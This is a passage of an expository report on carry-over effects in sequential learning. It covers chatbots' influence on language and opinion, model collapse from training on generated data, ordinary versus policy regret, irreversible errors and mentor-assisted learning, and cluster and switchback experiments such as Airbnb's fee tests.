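Saying "delve" instead of "explore" is hardly harmful. After mid-2024, use of "delve" in a general sample of podcasts fell to 35% below its expected level, perhaps because people had come to associate the word with chatbots. Newer GPT models also used it less. "Boast" and "meticulous" attracted less attention and stayed common. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people who use words associated with chatbots may now seem less competent, which could hurt non-native speakers who rely on chatbots for formal English. They did not measure this effect.

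Chatbot text has spread much further on the web than in speech. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages collected between 2019 and August 2026, using two detectors and correcting for their errors. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. That share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 in the two years before. The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, and 11.6% on the most central ones. These figures measure how common AI text is, not whether it is worse, and some of it, such as clear opening hours on a hairdresser's website, probably helps readers.

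### Variety in writing and opinion

Controlled studies are the best evidence that chatbots make people's work more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises several. Padmakumar and He found that people who wrote argumentative essays with a language model produced less varied essays as a group. Doshi and Hauser found that a model's ideas improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another. A reward based on one story at a time would reflect the improvement but not the loss of variety.

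The loss depends on how people use AI help. In an experiment on writing metaphors, *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) found that the loss came mainly from letting AI supply the ideas. When people came up with the ideas themselves, more diverse groups still produced more diverse metaphors.

Evidence from ordinary work is mixed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) reports that programmers' submissions became more alike in syntax after ChatGPT's release, with no comparable narrowing in meaning. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that traces of authors' native languages were fainter in research papers from the chatbot era, and faded further when a model rewrote the abstracts. The rewriting shows that a model can cause such a change, but the comparison between periods doesn't establish that chatbots caused the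 earlier fading. Neither change is clearly harmful, since uniform code and prose can be easier to read.

Convergence of opinion would be more serious. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model N − 1 users and one chatbot, all trying to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user gathers her own evidence and also hears the chatbot's estimate, which it has formed from the users' estimates. She treats it as independent, so she counts her own evidence twice, and the chatbot then learns from her inflated confidence. Let λ₁ be the weight that the chatbot gives to each user and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the chatbot, where 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. The group never settles on the truth if

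(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. But the result depends heavily on how λ₁ changes with the number of users. If the chatbot averages its users, giving each a weight of 0.01, lock-in requires λ₂ to exceed 1, which means users would have to trust the chatbot more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each person tends to fall as a group grows.

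They also simulated 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority that knew the group's opinions. On all four topics, the group converged on a view near one end of the scale. A language model played every part and followed instructions about how much to trust the authority, so the result is weak evidence about real people.

Their real-world test used 837,989 conversations from WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT records. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in users' messages, and checked whether its trend turned downwards when the site switched to a new GPT version. On their main measure, it did at all three switches they could test. Over the whole period, however, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. In a separate analysis of the most active users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after new versions,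 but only two of these results were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. The test shows when the drops occurred but not what caused them, because a new version may also change what people use the chatbot for. It also doesn't measure belief, since someone can ask about fewer political topics without changing her mind about any of them. A loss of variety isn't always harmful either, since it can come from people giving up a false belief.

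### Models trained on model output

The best-known warning about training on model output came from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write an artificial dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. When later models saw none of the original data, their *perplexity*, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, rose from 20 to 28 on the original kind of text. When each generation kept a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly.

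When models train on earlier models' output, rare material disappears first. Suppose one document in 1,000 describes a rare disease, and each model trains on 1,000 documents written by the previous one. There is a 37% chance that none of those documents mentions the disease, in which case no later model can learn about it. Shumailov and colleagues call the general decline in such models *model collapse*.

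In the main reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared replacing old data with adding to it. Their language models, with 9 to 125 million weights, got steadily worse when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but not when it was added to that data. For a simple linear model, they proved that replacement adds the same error in every generation, so the total grows without limit. With accumulation, the nth generation adds about 1/n² as much error as the first, and the total never exceeds about 1.6 times the first generation's error.

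Even with accumulation, error still rose slowly in a test with pictures of faces, and details such as glasses vanished. The "real" text in the language experiment was children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment provides little evidence about the variety of human writing.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) appears to contradict this reply, since it proves that collapse generally persists in a mixture of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Much of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means, and *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. Error can stay bounded and still be higher than with real data alone, which counts as collapse under some definitions but not others. *Position* concludes that companies can readily avoid the catastrophic versions, but that the loss of rare cases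 is a genuine threat that could mainly harm marginalised groups.

Newer work supports that middle position. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that a simple statistical model collapses when synthetic data fully replace real data, and argues that keeping even 1% real data changes that outcome. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another. In these networks, a model can train entirely on synthetic text without collapsing if the text comes from a model with stable sources of data, but it collapses if its data come, directly or through other models, from one without such sources.

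These experiments show cause because the researchers controlled what each model learned from. But the models were small, and none of this work shows that a chatbot in public use has become worse for this reason. Companies can also keep text from before 2022, but it doesn't cover later events, and Yakura and colleagues point out that newer human language is no longer fully independent of chatbots. Even a perfect filter for machine-written pages would let through the transcript of a podcast host who had learned to say "meticulous" from ChatGPT.

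### Harms too small for one conversation's reward

If a chatbot gets worse because its company trained it on poor data, the effect passes through the program's memory, and each bad answer adds to regret in the conversation where it occurs. A change in what people say and believe, however, is carry-over. It can break independent start by changing what the next user asks, or stable response by changing how that user responds to the reply.

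Neither kind of harm appears in the reward of the conversation that helped to cause it. Suppose a billion conversations take place one after another. In each, a standard answer is worth 0.01 more to the user than a more original one, but it lowers the value of every later conversation by 0.0000000001. Always giving the standard answer gains 10 million in total and loses about 50 million. The first answer alone takes a total of 0.1 from later users, ten times what its own user gained, but no single person loses enough to notice.

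No trial could detect the effect of one answer either. If the value of a conversation typically varies by 0.3, detecting an effect that small would take about 10¹⁹ conversations, ten billion times as many as in the example. An A/B test of the two kinds of answer would also miss the harm, because both groups of users read the same web and talk to each other. The trial of alternate patients missed the harm from antibiotics in the same way.

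A penalty in the reward could in principle correct this for antibiotics, where more resistance is always bad. Setting a penalty for chatbot text would be harder, because a shared phrase may make people easier to understand. A company would first have to find out whether the total effect is harmful.

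## What a regret bound means when units affect one another

The table rates each main case on the four conditions. "Holds" means the condition is plausible and no strong evidence counts against it. "Fails" means there is a clear way the condition could be violated.

| Unit | Independent start | Stable response | Complete loss | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient in a trial for a non-infectious disease | Holds | Holds | Unclear | Holds |
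| Health-app message | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Health-app user | Holds | Holds | Unclear | Holds |
| Patient given an antibiotic | Fails if the state includes resistance | Fails if it doesn't | Fails | Holds |
| Patient in a risky early trial | Unclear | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Visit to a recommender site | Fails | Unclear | Fails | Holds |
| User of a recommender site | Unclear | Holds | Fails | Holds |
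| Chatbot conversation | Fails | Fails | Fails | Unclear |
| Chatbot user | Unclear | Unclear | Fails | Holds |
| Coding session on shared code | Fails | Unclear | Fails | Holds |
| Simulated coding run | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |

Only the simulated run meets all four conditions, and only while its isolation works. Among the live cases, the patient in a trial for a non-infectious disease and the health-app user come closest.

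When a condition of a regret bound is violated, sometimes the theorem no longer applies, so the regret has no guaranteed limit. In other cases the theorem still applies and the regret is small, but that regret compares the learner with the wrong benchmark.

### When the theorem no longer applies

The algorithm of Dann and colleagues counts what happened after each treatment at each grade of illness. The proof requires those counts to come from one fixed set of probabilities, which is the stable response condition. In the example of the 10,000 prescriptions, those probabilities change. After 5,000 broad prescriptions, the drug has cured about 90% of patients, but the next patient's chance is only 85%. The algorithm would therefore overestimate that chance by about 5 percentage points, even though the usual margin of error for 5,000 patients is less than one point.

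The algorithm might still choose well in such a town. The theorem just gives no reason to expect it.

### When the comparison is wrong

The bound can still hold when patients' starting states are not independent. The second algorithm of Dann and colleagues allows an adversary, a hypothetical opponent who makes the problem as hard as possible, to choose the measurements with which each patient arrives. Its guarantee therefore covers any sequence of patients, including one that the clinic's own actions produced.

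Suppose that the best policy has an expected return of 4.5 for a mild chest infection and 2 for a grave one. In its first month, the clinic's program prescribes a drug with miserable side effects, and people in the town start waiting until they are gravely ill to come in. The program then learns to treat grave cases perfectly. Its next 1,000 patients have an average return of 2, the same as the best policy would have achieved with them, so they add nothing to the regret. If the program had not frightened people off, those patients would have arrived with mild infections and had an average return of 4.5. The town has lost 2,500 units of return, but the regret formula includes none of this loss because it starts the best policy from the state sₖ in which each patient arrived.

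### Ordinary regret and policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, gave a second definition of regret that corrects this comparison. Their learner chooses an action Xₜ for each unit t = 1, …, T and suffers a loss fₜ between 0 and 1. The action could be one drug, or a whole policy for treating a patient. The loss can depend on every action up to that point, so they write it as fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ). For a fixed alternative action y,

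Ordinary regret = Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, Xₜ) − Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y)

Policy regret = Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, Xₜ) − Σ fₜ(y, …, y, y)

Both sums run over all T units, and in both cases y is the alternative that makes the regret largest. If the learner chooses at random, expected losses replace actual ones.

The two definitions agree when earlier actions don't affect later losses. Otherwise, nobody could carry out the benchmark in ordinary regret, which gives every patient y while the world reacts as if they had received X₁, X₂ and so on. Policy regret instead uses the losses that would have followed if the learner had chosen y from the beginning.

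Arora and colleagues point out that a learner can keep its ordinary regret low by making the alternatives do badly too. Suppose one action always causes the next unit to lose 1, whatever the learner does with that unit. A learner that keeps repeating this action has almost no ordinary regret, because every alternative would have done just as badly at each step.

In the antibiotic example, the two measures rank the drugs in opposite orders.

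| Plan | Expected cures | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always broad | 8,500 | 0 | 500 |
| Always narrow | 9,000 | 500 | 0 |
| Narrow for 7,500 patients, then broad | 9,063 | 375 | −63 |

The last plan has a negative policy regret because the benchmark includes only plans that use one drug throughout.

Sometimes no learner can keep both ordinary regret and policy regret low. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. If the learner's previous two actions matched, it earns ½ for repeating that action and 1 for switching. If they differed, it earns nothing, whatever it does next. Repeating one action for 1,000 rounds earns about 500, and no other plan earns noticeably more. Its ordinary regret is still about 500, because in any single round the other action would have earned 1. A learner that alternates between two actions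 has almost no ordinary regret, because every action would have earned 0 in nearly every round, but its policy regret is about 500 because it earns almost nothing.

The same paper argues that this conflict may not arise in practice when the other side is also a learner pursuing its own interests. If both sides use algorithms that change their behaviour gradually, as several standard ones do, low ordinary regret implies low policy regret. But for this result, the paper defines policy regret by replacing only the learner's most recent actions and keeping the earlier history, so the result does not help with lasting harms.

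Policy regret also doesn't repair a failure of complete loss, because harm to people who never become patients appears in neither sum.

### A first choice that decides every later loss

Policy regret measures the right thing, but no algorithm can guarantee that it will be small in every possible world. Suppose a website shows each of 1,000 users either design A or design B. The first user loses nothing. Every later user loses 1 if the first user saw A and nothing if the first user saw B, whichever design they see themselves.

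A site that starts with A causes a total loss of 999. Its ordinary regret is zero because neither design would have helped any later user. Its policy regret is 999, since showing B from the start would have caused no loss.

A more careful algorithm could not avoid this, because the site has to choose a design for the first user before it has any data, and in another world B could be the disastrous choice. If the site starts with A with probability p, its expected loss is 999p in the first world and 999(1 − p) in the second. At least one of these is 499.5 or more. Later data cannot help because only the first choice affects the loss.

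Doubling the number of users roughly doubles this loss, so the average per user doesn't fall towards zero. Theorists call regret *sublinear* when it grows more slowly than the number of units, so its average goes to zero. Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm has sublinear policy regret against every adversary with an unlimited memory. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Learning Live?*, prove a similar lower bound, (T − 1)/2, for systems that choose between language-model configurations while the effects of earlier choices persist. One of their examples is a coding agent whose edits remain in its workspace.

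The theorem means that a guarantee has to exclude such worlds, not that most real worlds are like this. A hospital that wants a bound on policy regret must therefore know something about how long the effects of its mistakes last.

### Effects that fade

One sufficient assumption is that a decision no longer has any effect after m further units. The 2012 paper by Arora and colleagues shows how to adapt an ordinary algorithm to this case:

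1. Divide the T units into blocks of τ units, where τ is greater than m.
2. Let the algorithm choose one action for a block, and use it for every unit in the block.
3. Give the algorithm the block's average loss, as if the block were a single unit.
4. Repeat with the next block.

The first m units in a block may still feel the effects of the previous one. After that, the losses are exactly what they would have been if the learner had used the same action from the beginning. If the original algorithm's ordinary regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the policy regret of the adapted version is at most

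τ × R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The first term is the regret from learning. There are only T/τ blocks to learn from, and each mistake now affects τ units. The second term allows a full loss of 1 for each of the m affected units in every block. The last term covers an unfinished final block.

Suppose a system serves a million users, chooses between two actions for each, and each action's effects last for ten users. For EXP3, a standard algorithm that favours actions with low losses so far, R(J) is about 3.1√J. Without carry-over, the regret bound would be about 3,100, or 0.003 per user. With carry-over, the bound depends on block length.

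| Block length τ | Learning | Carry-over | Unfinished block | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14,000 | 500,000 | 20 | about 514,000 |
| 345 | 58,000 | 29,000 | 345 | about 87,000 |
| 5,000 | 220,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | about 227,000 |

If blocks are too short, carry-over affects too many units, and if they are too long, there are too few blocks to learn from. The best length is near 345, which gives a bound of 0.087 per user, almost 30 times the bound without carry-over. Choosing this length requires knowing m, but the paper also gives a length that doesn't depend on m. That length is 47 here, and it gives a total bound of about 234,000.

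The learning term grows as √(Tτ) and the carry-over term as T/τ, so the best block length τ grows in proportion to T^(1/3). Both terms then grow as T^(2/3), whereas regret without carry-over grows as T^(1/2). For a million users, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and T^(1/2) is 1,000. Average regret per user also falls more slowly with carry-over, so halving it takes eight times as many users instead of four.

In 2014, Ofer Dekel and colleagues proved that when an algorithm observes only the loss from the action it took, the best regret bound it can guarantee in general is of order T^(2/3). This holds even when earlier actions affect later losses only through a penalty for switching actions.

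Two papers from 2026 recover the faster rate by making stronger assumptions. Kim and colleagues assume that after each round the learner can find out what every option would have lost if it had been in use from the beginning. The learner then favours options with low losses and rarely switches between them. In the example above, their bound on policy regret would be about 5,300 instead of 87,000. If the learner checks only one randomly chosen option per round, the bound rises only to about 5,500. A software company can sometimes get this information by running copies of a workspace, each with its own configuration, but nobody can run a copy of a town to see what would have happened if everyone had received the other antibiotic.

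*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) studies a setting closer to patients and users, in which each episode has H decisions and the learner sees only part of the state. An opponent adapts to the policies the learner used in the last m episodes. The algorithm runs each new policy for m − 1 episodes without keeping the data, so that the opponent has time to adjust. It then collects data and replaces the policy if the results contradict the model used to choose it. Its policy regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors.

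This doesn't contradict the 2014 result, because the earlier theorems let losses change arbitrarily from round to round, while Arora's opponent always reacts by the same rule. That rule must belong to a family the learner knows and respond smoothly to changes of policy, and the learner's observations must reveal enough about the hidden state. Even then, the algorithm has to solve a planning problem that is computationally intractable in general, so the result mainly shows how much data is needed.

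Real effects seldom end abruptly after m units. Arora also covers an opponent whose memory of each policy shrinks by a constant factor γ per episode. Over T episodes, the algorithm treats this as a memory of about ln(2T)/(1 − γ) episodes. If T is one million, the memory is 146 episodes when γ is 0.9 and 1,451 when γ is 0.99.

### Which real effects fade

The memory m is measured in units, not days. If a clinic treats 1,000 patients a year and each prescription's effect on resistance lasts two years, m is 2,000. With two drugs and EXP3, the bound is uninformative until the clinic has treated about 150,000 patients, which would take 150 years. A popular chatbot has far more conversations, but m grows with their number. If one conversation can influence anyone for a week, m includes every other conversation that week.

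Several real effects probably fade, such as those of drugs that leave the body, spores in a hospital bed, and a patient's own added risk of resistance. Irritation with an app's messages may also fade if the messages stop, though nobody has measured how quickly.

Other effects have no obvious end. A death is permanent, and a closed trial may never reopen. In the model of Shah and colleagues, a site's past successes attract similar users indefinitely, so no finite m describes the effect. Duplicated code lasts until somebody removes it. Some changes in language seem to fade while others last, since podcasters came to use "delve" less but kept using "meticulous".

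Clearing only part of the process's memory is not enough. Kim and colleagues give the example of a system that clears its stored data but continues to select tasks according to its first action, so its losses still depend on that action. Clearing a chatbot's history has the same limitation, because the user still remembers earlier conversations.

### Heaven or Hell

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call the difficulty of permanent effects the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. A learner has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. The learner risks permanently low reward if it tries an unfamiliar action, but may miss permanently high reward if it never does.

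Plaut and colleagues sort the ways around this problem into three groups. Most research assumes that the learner can recover from every error. Some assumes that the learner has prior knowledge, such as exactly which actions are dangerous or one safe policy. The third group lets the learner ask for help.

The assumption that errors are recoverable takes several forms. The episodic model assumes a periodic reset. Other models assume that every state can be reached from every other, so the learner can always return from a bad one. A less obvious form is to judge the learner only by how well it acts from its current state. By that standard, a learner in Hell has succeeded, because every action there earns the same reward. Ordinary regret also judges the learner this way, so using it leaves out unrecoverable errors almost as completely as assuming a reset does.

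A reset solves the problem only if it restores everything that affects the next episode. Kim and colleagues prove a regret bound for K episodes of H rounds, each run in a fresh *sandbox*, an isolated copy of the same starting environment. After every episode, the learner finds out how every available policy would have performed. With 100 policies, the regret is at most about 1.5H√K. For 10,000 episodes of 50 rounds, the bound is about 7,600 out of a possible 500,000.

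This is a bound on policy regret only if the tasks don't depend on what happened in earlier episodes. If they do, Kim and colleagues note, it bounds only ordinary regret, which is regret on the sequence of tasks that actually occurred. Suppose a coding assistant starts every session with a clean copy of the files, but after it makes one serious mistake, developers lose trust in it and give it only trivial tasks. It does them perfectly and has no further ordinary regret, although it would have been far more useful if it had avoided the mistake.

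### Asking a mentor

Plaut and colleagues' own solution is a *mentor*, such as a doctor who supervises a surgical robot. At any step, the learner can ask what the mentor would do and then do it. The algorithm takes its intended action if the mentor has already recommended that action in a sufficiently similar state, and otherwise asks for help.

Their theorem covers worlds with irreversible errors, no resets and infinitely many states. As the number of steps grows, the learner's average reward approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps at which it asks for help goes to zero. The theorem compares the learner's reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, in the states that the mentor's own actions would have led to. A learner that ruins its prospects on the first day therefore gets no credit for doing as well as possible afterwards, as under policy regret.

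The result depends on several assumptions:

- Advice for one state must remain nearly as good in similar states, and the learner must be able to tell how similar two states are.
- The mentor's behaviour must follow a rule from a class that is simple enough to learn.
- The mentor must be available whenever the learner asks, and must answer before it acts.

Questions can also remain frequent for a very long time. If n numbers describe a state, the upper limit on questions over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constant factors, that is about 32,000 questions in a million steps when n = 1, and 530,000 when n = 10. With ten numbers, halving the share of steps that need a question takes about four million times as many steps. A real system might need far fewer questions, but a hospital could not plan its staffing from these upper limits.

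A more basic limitation is that asking for help protects later patients only from dangers the mentor understands. In the antibiotic example, a conscientious doctor who can't see resistance building up might recommend the broad drug every time. A learner that follows her advice has no regret relative to her, however much that advice harms later patients.

### When ordinary regret is still informative

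Ordinary regret can still be useful when carry-over between units is small. For example, a nurse getting slightly better at handling one drug's side effects would not be a reason to discard the results of a large drug trial. A known limit on the total carry-over from each unit also limits the error from using ordinary regret.

Write c(s, t) for the most that changing the decision in unit s could change the loss of a later unit t, whatever the decisions in other units. Suppose that for every s, these effects on all later units add up to at most c. For any alternative y, the definitions give

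Policy regret − ordinary regret = Σ [fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y) − fₜ(y, …, y, y)].

Inside the brackets, unit t receives y both times, so only its history differs. The history X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁ can be turned into y, …, y by changing one decision at a time, and changing the decision in unit s alters the loss by at most c(s, t). Adding up these changes over all later units gives at most c for each s. There are T units, so

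policy regret ≤ ordinary regret + cT.

Policy regret per unit is therefore at most ordinary regret per unit plus c. With more data, an algorithm can bring ordinary regret per unit close to zero, but c remains.

For example, patients in the New York study had roughly one extra infection per 1,000 when the bed's previous occupant had taken antibiotics. If the antibiotics caused all of that difference, each infection counted as a loss of 1 and nothing else carried over, c would be 0.001. A bound of 0.05 on average ordinary regret would become 0.051 for policy regret, and the increase would hardly matter. But the infected patients might infect others, and c would then have to include those cases too.

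A similar argument shows when a learner can safely choose whatever is best for the current unit. If one action beats every alternative by at least Δ for that unit, and c is less than Δ, then always using that action also beats always using any alternative. In the antibiotic example, the broad drug's advantage is 0.05, but each prescription lowers later patients' combined outcomes by an average of 0.1, so the condition fails. If that harm were a fifth as large, or 0.02 on average, the broad drug would be the right choice throughout.

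A decision's total effect on later units has to be small, not just its effect on the next unit. Suppose a decision changes the next unit's loss by 0.001, and the effect then shrinks by a constant factor γ with each unit. The total is 0.001/(1 − γ), which is 0.01 if γ is 0.9. If γ is 0.999, the total is 1, which makes the bound uninformative even though the effect on the next unit is the same. The standard chatbot answers caused harm this way, through tiny effects on a huge number of later users.

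Some evidence from software suggests that carry-over can be small. Kim and colleagues tested a language model that wrote database queries during a conversation and could see its earlier queries. Changing the model's configuration much less often made only a small difference to its estimated losses. Earlier queries may have had little effect, or their helpful and harmful effects may have largely cancelled out. Each conversation ended in a reset, so the test couldn't detect effects that lasted beyond a conversation.

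Blocks can remove the extra cT term when effects fade fast enough. Kim and colleagues show that a block method adds regret from carry-over once per block instead of once per unit, provided that the total influence of everything before the block is finite. If that influence is at most 1 for the first unit in a block and falls by a tenth with each unit, the total is at most 10. This adds the same amount to the regret bound as effects that last at full strength for ten units and then stop.

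The main practical difficulty is finding c. As with antibiotic resistance, c can't be estimated from the learner's own records, and for rare disasters there may be no outside evidence until it is too late. In the treatment programme that closes after a death, one riskier dose early on has an expected carry-over of about 2, twice the largest loss that any one patient can suffer. When carry-over is this large, even zero ordinary regret gives no assurance about the programme as a whole.

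## Larger units: clusters, blocks of time and whole deployments

When patients infect one another, a natural fix is to treat the whole hospital or town as one episode. Then, if an antibiotic given to one patient harms the patient in the next bed, the harm lowers the return of the episode in which the program prescribed the drug. A week or an entire deployment could also serve as an episode. The fix works if the effects of the program's actions stay inside the larger unit.

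Experimenters already group units for a related reason. They want to know what would happen if everyone received a new policy, and they can't find out by giving it to scattered individuals who affect their neighbours.

### Clusters of competing homes

Airbnb, a website for renting homes, tested a higher guest fee in March 2019. A higher fee on one home makes similar homes nearby look cheaper, which can distort an ordinary test. Suppose two equal groups of homes would each get 100 bookings at the low fee, and 90 if every home charged the high fee. If only one group charges the high fee, ten of its guests still don't book, and another five book in the cheaper group instead. The groups then get 85 and 105 bookings, so comparing them gives a loss of 20, twice the true loss of 10.

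*Cluster randomisation* reduces this error by giving the same treatment to a whole group of units that affect one another. Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, compared it with ordinary randomisation on 2.6 million Airbnb homes:

1. They used records of which homes people viewed in the same search session to work out which homes competed.
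2. A program repeatedly split the homes into smaller groups of close competitors, with a size limit of 1,000.
3. In a quarter of these clusters, chosen at random, each home had its own even chance of a higher or a lower fee.
4. In the other clusters, all the homes in a cluster got the same fee, also chosen at random.
5. After six days, the researchers compared the effect of the fee on bookings under the two methods.

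The higher fee appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per home with ordinary randomisation and by 0.277 with clusters. Interference therefore accounted for about 20% of the ordinary estimate, give or take 9 percentage points. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, multiplies all bookings by a constant to keep the real numbers confidential. The later version probably does too, so the ratio of the two estimates is more informative than the estimates themselves.

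The true distortion may be larger than 20%, because some guests compare homes in different clusters. Clustering also made the experiment less efficient, because homes in the same cluster tend to do well or badly together. The clustered part included three times as many homes as the ordinary part, but its estimate was only about as precise. A month later, Airbnb swapped the two groups' fees for a week to offset any harm to hosts.

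Ignoring interference exaggerated the effect here because the homes compete. Where people help or encourage one another, ignoring it usually makes the effect look smaller, as in the half-vaccinated towns. Trencséni (2023), in *Monte Carlo Experiments of Network Effects in Randomized Controlled Trials*, simulated a feature that leads people on a social network to post more, which encourages their friends to post too. Users with the feature had many friends without it, so they got less encouragement than they would after a full release. They also encouraged friends in the comparison group to post more. Both made the feature look less effective than it was. Enlarging the test group didn't reduce this error, but choosing it in clusters of connected users did.

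*Network experimentation at scale* (2020) reports the same pattern in a real Facebook test of a change to how people view "stories", the site's short-lived posts. Randomising individual viewers showed no significant effect on the people who create stories, while randomising clusters showed a larger effect. When viewers are randomised individually, a creator's viewers usually fall into both groups, so creators in both groups get replies from viewers with and without the change.

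### A whole city that switches back and forth

Clusters work badly for a taxi app, because its drivers roam the whole city and compete for the same passengers. A *switchback experiment* instead alternates the entire market between two policies. Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, describe how companies treat a city as a single unit and assign policies to periods of time. A simple version has four steps:

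1. Divide two weeks into blocks of, for example, two hours.
2. At the start of each block, toss a coin to choose the policy for every driver in the city.
3. After each switch, discard the first part of the block, while the city still feels the effects of the previous policy.
4. Compare the average results of the two policies in the remaining time.

This is a crossover trial with a city in place of a patient. The discarded time, called a *burn-in*, serves the same purpose as a washout, except that the new policy is already running during it. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) traces the design to studies from the 1930s and 1940s that alternated the diets of dairy cows.

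King (2022), in *Determining the best way to route drivers for ridesharing via reinforcement learning*, describes how Chengchun Shi and colleagues used real data to compare two policies for sending drivers to passengers. They checked the results once a day after the first week and found a significant difference on day 12. A company that waited until day 14 would have used the worse policy half the time for two more days.

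Hu and Wager use a similar choice to explain how carry-over can distort a switchback. One policy sends the nearest driver to each passenger, and the other keeps some drivers back for places where demand will soon rise. Just after a switch, the first policy benefits from the good driver positions left by the second, while the second starts from the bad positions left by the first. Suppose that, used permanently, the first policy finds a driver for 80% of passengers and the second for 90%, but that each finds one for 85% in the first hour after a switch. If the city alternates every two hours, the averages are 82.5% and 87.5%, so the measured difference is half the true one. Discarding the first hour of each block corrects this but leaves only half the data.

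Hu and Wager prove that without a burn-in, the error can't shrink faster than T^(−1/3), where T is the length of the experiment. Halving the error then requires an experiment eight times as long. With a well-chosen burn-in, it requires one a little more than four times as long. They assume that the effects of past decisions fade exponentially, which excludes effects that accumulate or persist.

That assumption is plausible for drivers' positions. Bojinov and colleagues cite evidence that the effects of a temporary price rise on a ride-hailing platform typically fade within one or two hours. The assumption is much less plausible when a bad policy makes a driver quit, because she is then missing from later blocks under both policies. Holtz and colleagues consider switchbacks hard to use on Airbnb because guests often return to the site for days or weeks before they book.

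### Comparing designs to detect carry-over

If homes didn't affect one another, the estimates from Airbnb's two methods would have differed only by chance, so comparing them tests for interference. The gap between 0.345 and 0.277 was too large for chance to explain.

Such a test can easily miss a real problem. In a second Airbnb experiment, on 4.6 million homes, Holtz and colleagues tested a change that raised the prices the site suggested to hosts. Ordinary randomisation showed a significant loss of bookings, while cluster randomisation showed a smaller loss that chance could explain. Their best estimate was that interference caused 54% of the loss measured with ordinary randomisation, but the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. Many hosts ignored the suggestions, which weakened the effect, and the experiment could have detected only an extremely severe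 distortion.

Bojinov and colleagues use a similar comparison to find out how long carry-over lasts. A company runs one switchback designed for effects that last one hour and another designed for effects that last two. If the effects are gone after an hour, the two estimates should agree. In their simulations, the effects lasted two periods, and the design that assumed one period measured only two-thirds of the total effect. With one-hour periods, single simulated tests of 210 and 1,020 hours did not detect a significant difference between the designs, but one of 2,010 hours, or 12 weeks, did.

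One recommendation is to run an experiment for more than 100 times as long as the carry-over lasts. That is practical for effects that fade in an hour. If an antibiotic's effect on resistance lasts two years, the experiment would take more than 200 years in a single town. Using many towns would shorten it, provided the towns don't affect one another.

*Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026), which develops another test for carry-over, warns that switchbacks can produce many observations from few independent assignments. A two-week experiment with two-hour blocks has only 168 assignments, even if it records a million rides, so the number of observations can make it look more informative than it is.

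### The cost of merging patients

A learner that uses larger episodes also has fewer of them. The regret bound of Dann and colleagues can be used to estimate the cost, although they don't make this calculation themselves. Suppose that m patients, treated one after another, form one episode. The horizon H becomes mH and the number of episodes K becomes K/m, so the first term of the bound becomes

√(SA × (mH)² × K/m) = √m × √(SAH²K).

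The largest possible total loss is still KH, because the number of patients is unchanged and each can still lose at most H. Merging 100 patients therefore makes the first term ten times as large without raising this maximum. The second term, S²AH³, grows by a factor of m³.

The table applies this to the chest clinic, with ten states, three actions, five days per patient and a million patients. It sets the omitted factors to one. The largest possible loss is 5 million throughout.

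| Patients per episode | Episodes | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 27,000 | 37,500 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 87,000 | 37.5 million |
| 100 | 10,000 | 274,000 | 37.5 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 27 million | 3.75 × 10²² |

With ten patients per episode, the second term alone is more than seven times the largest possible loss, so the bound is uninformative. A better algorithm or proof might shrink that term, so the first term is the fairer guide to the effect of larger episodes. It stays below the largest possible loss until an episode contains more than about 33,000 patients.

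If all K patients form one episode, then m = K and the first term is KH√(SA). Since there is at least one state and one action, this term is at least KH, the largest possible loss, so the bound is uninformative however many patients the clinic treats. Regret bounds work by limiting how many episodes a learner needs to improve, and here the learner has no later episode in which to use what it learned.

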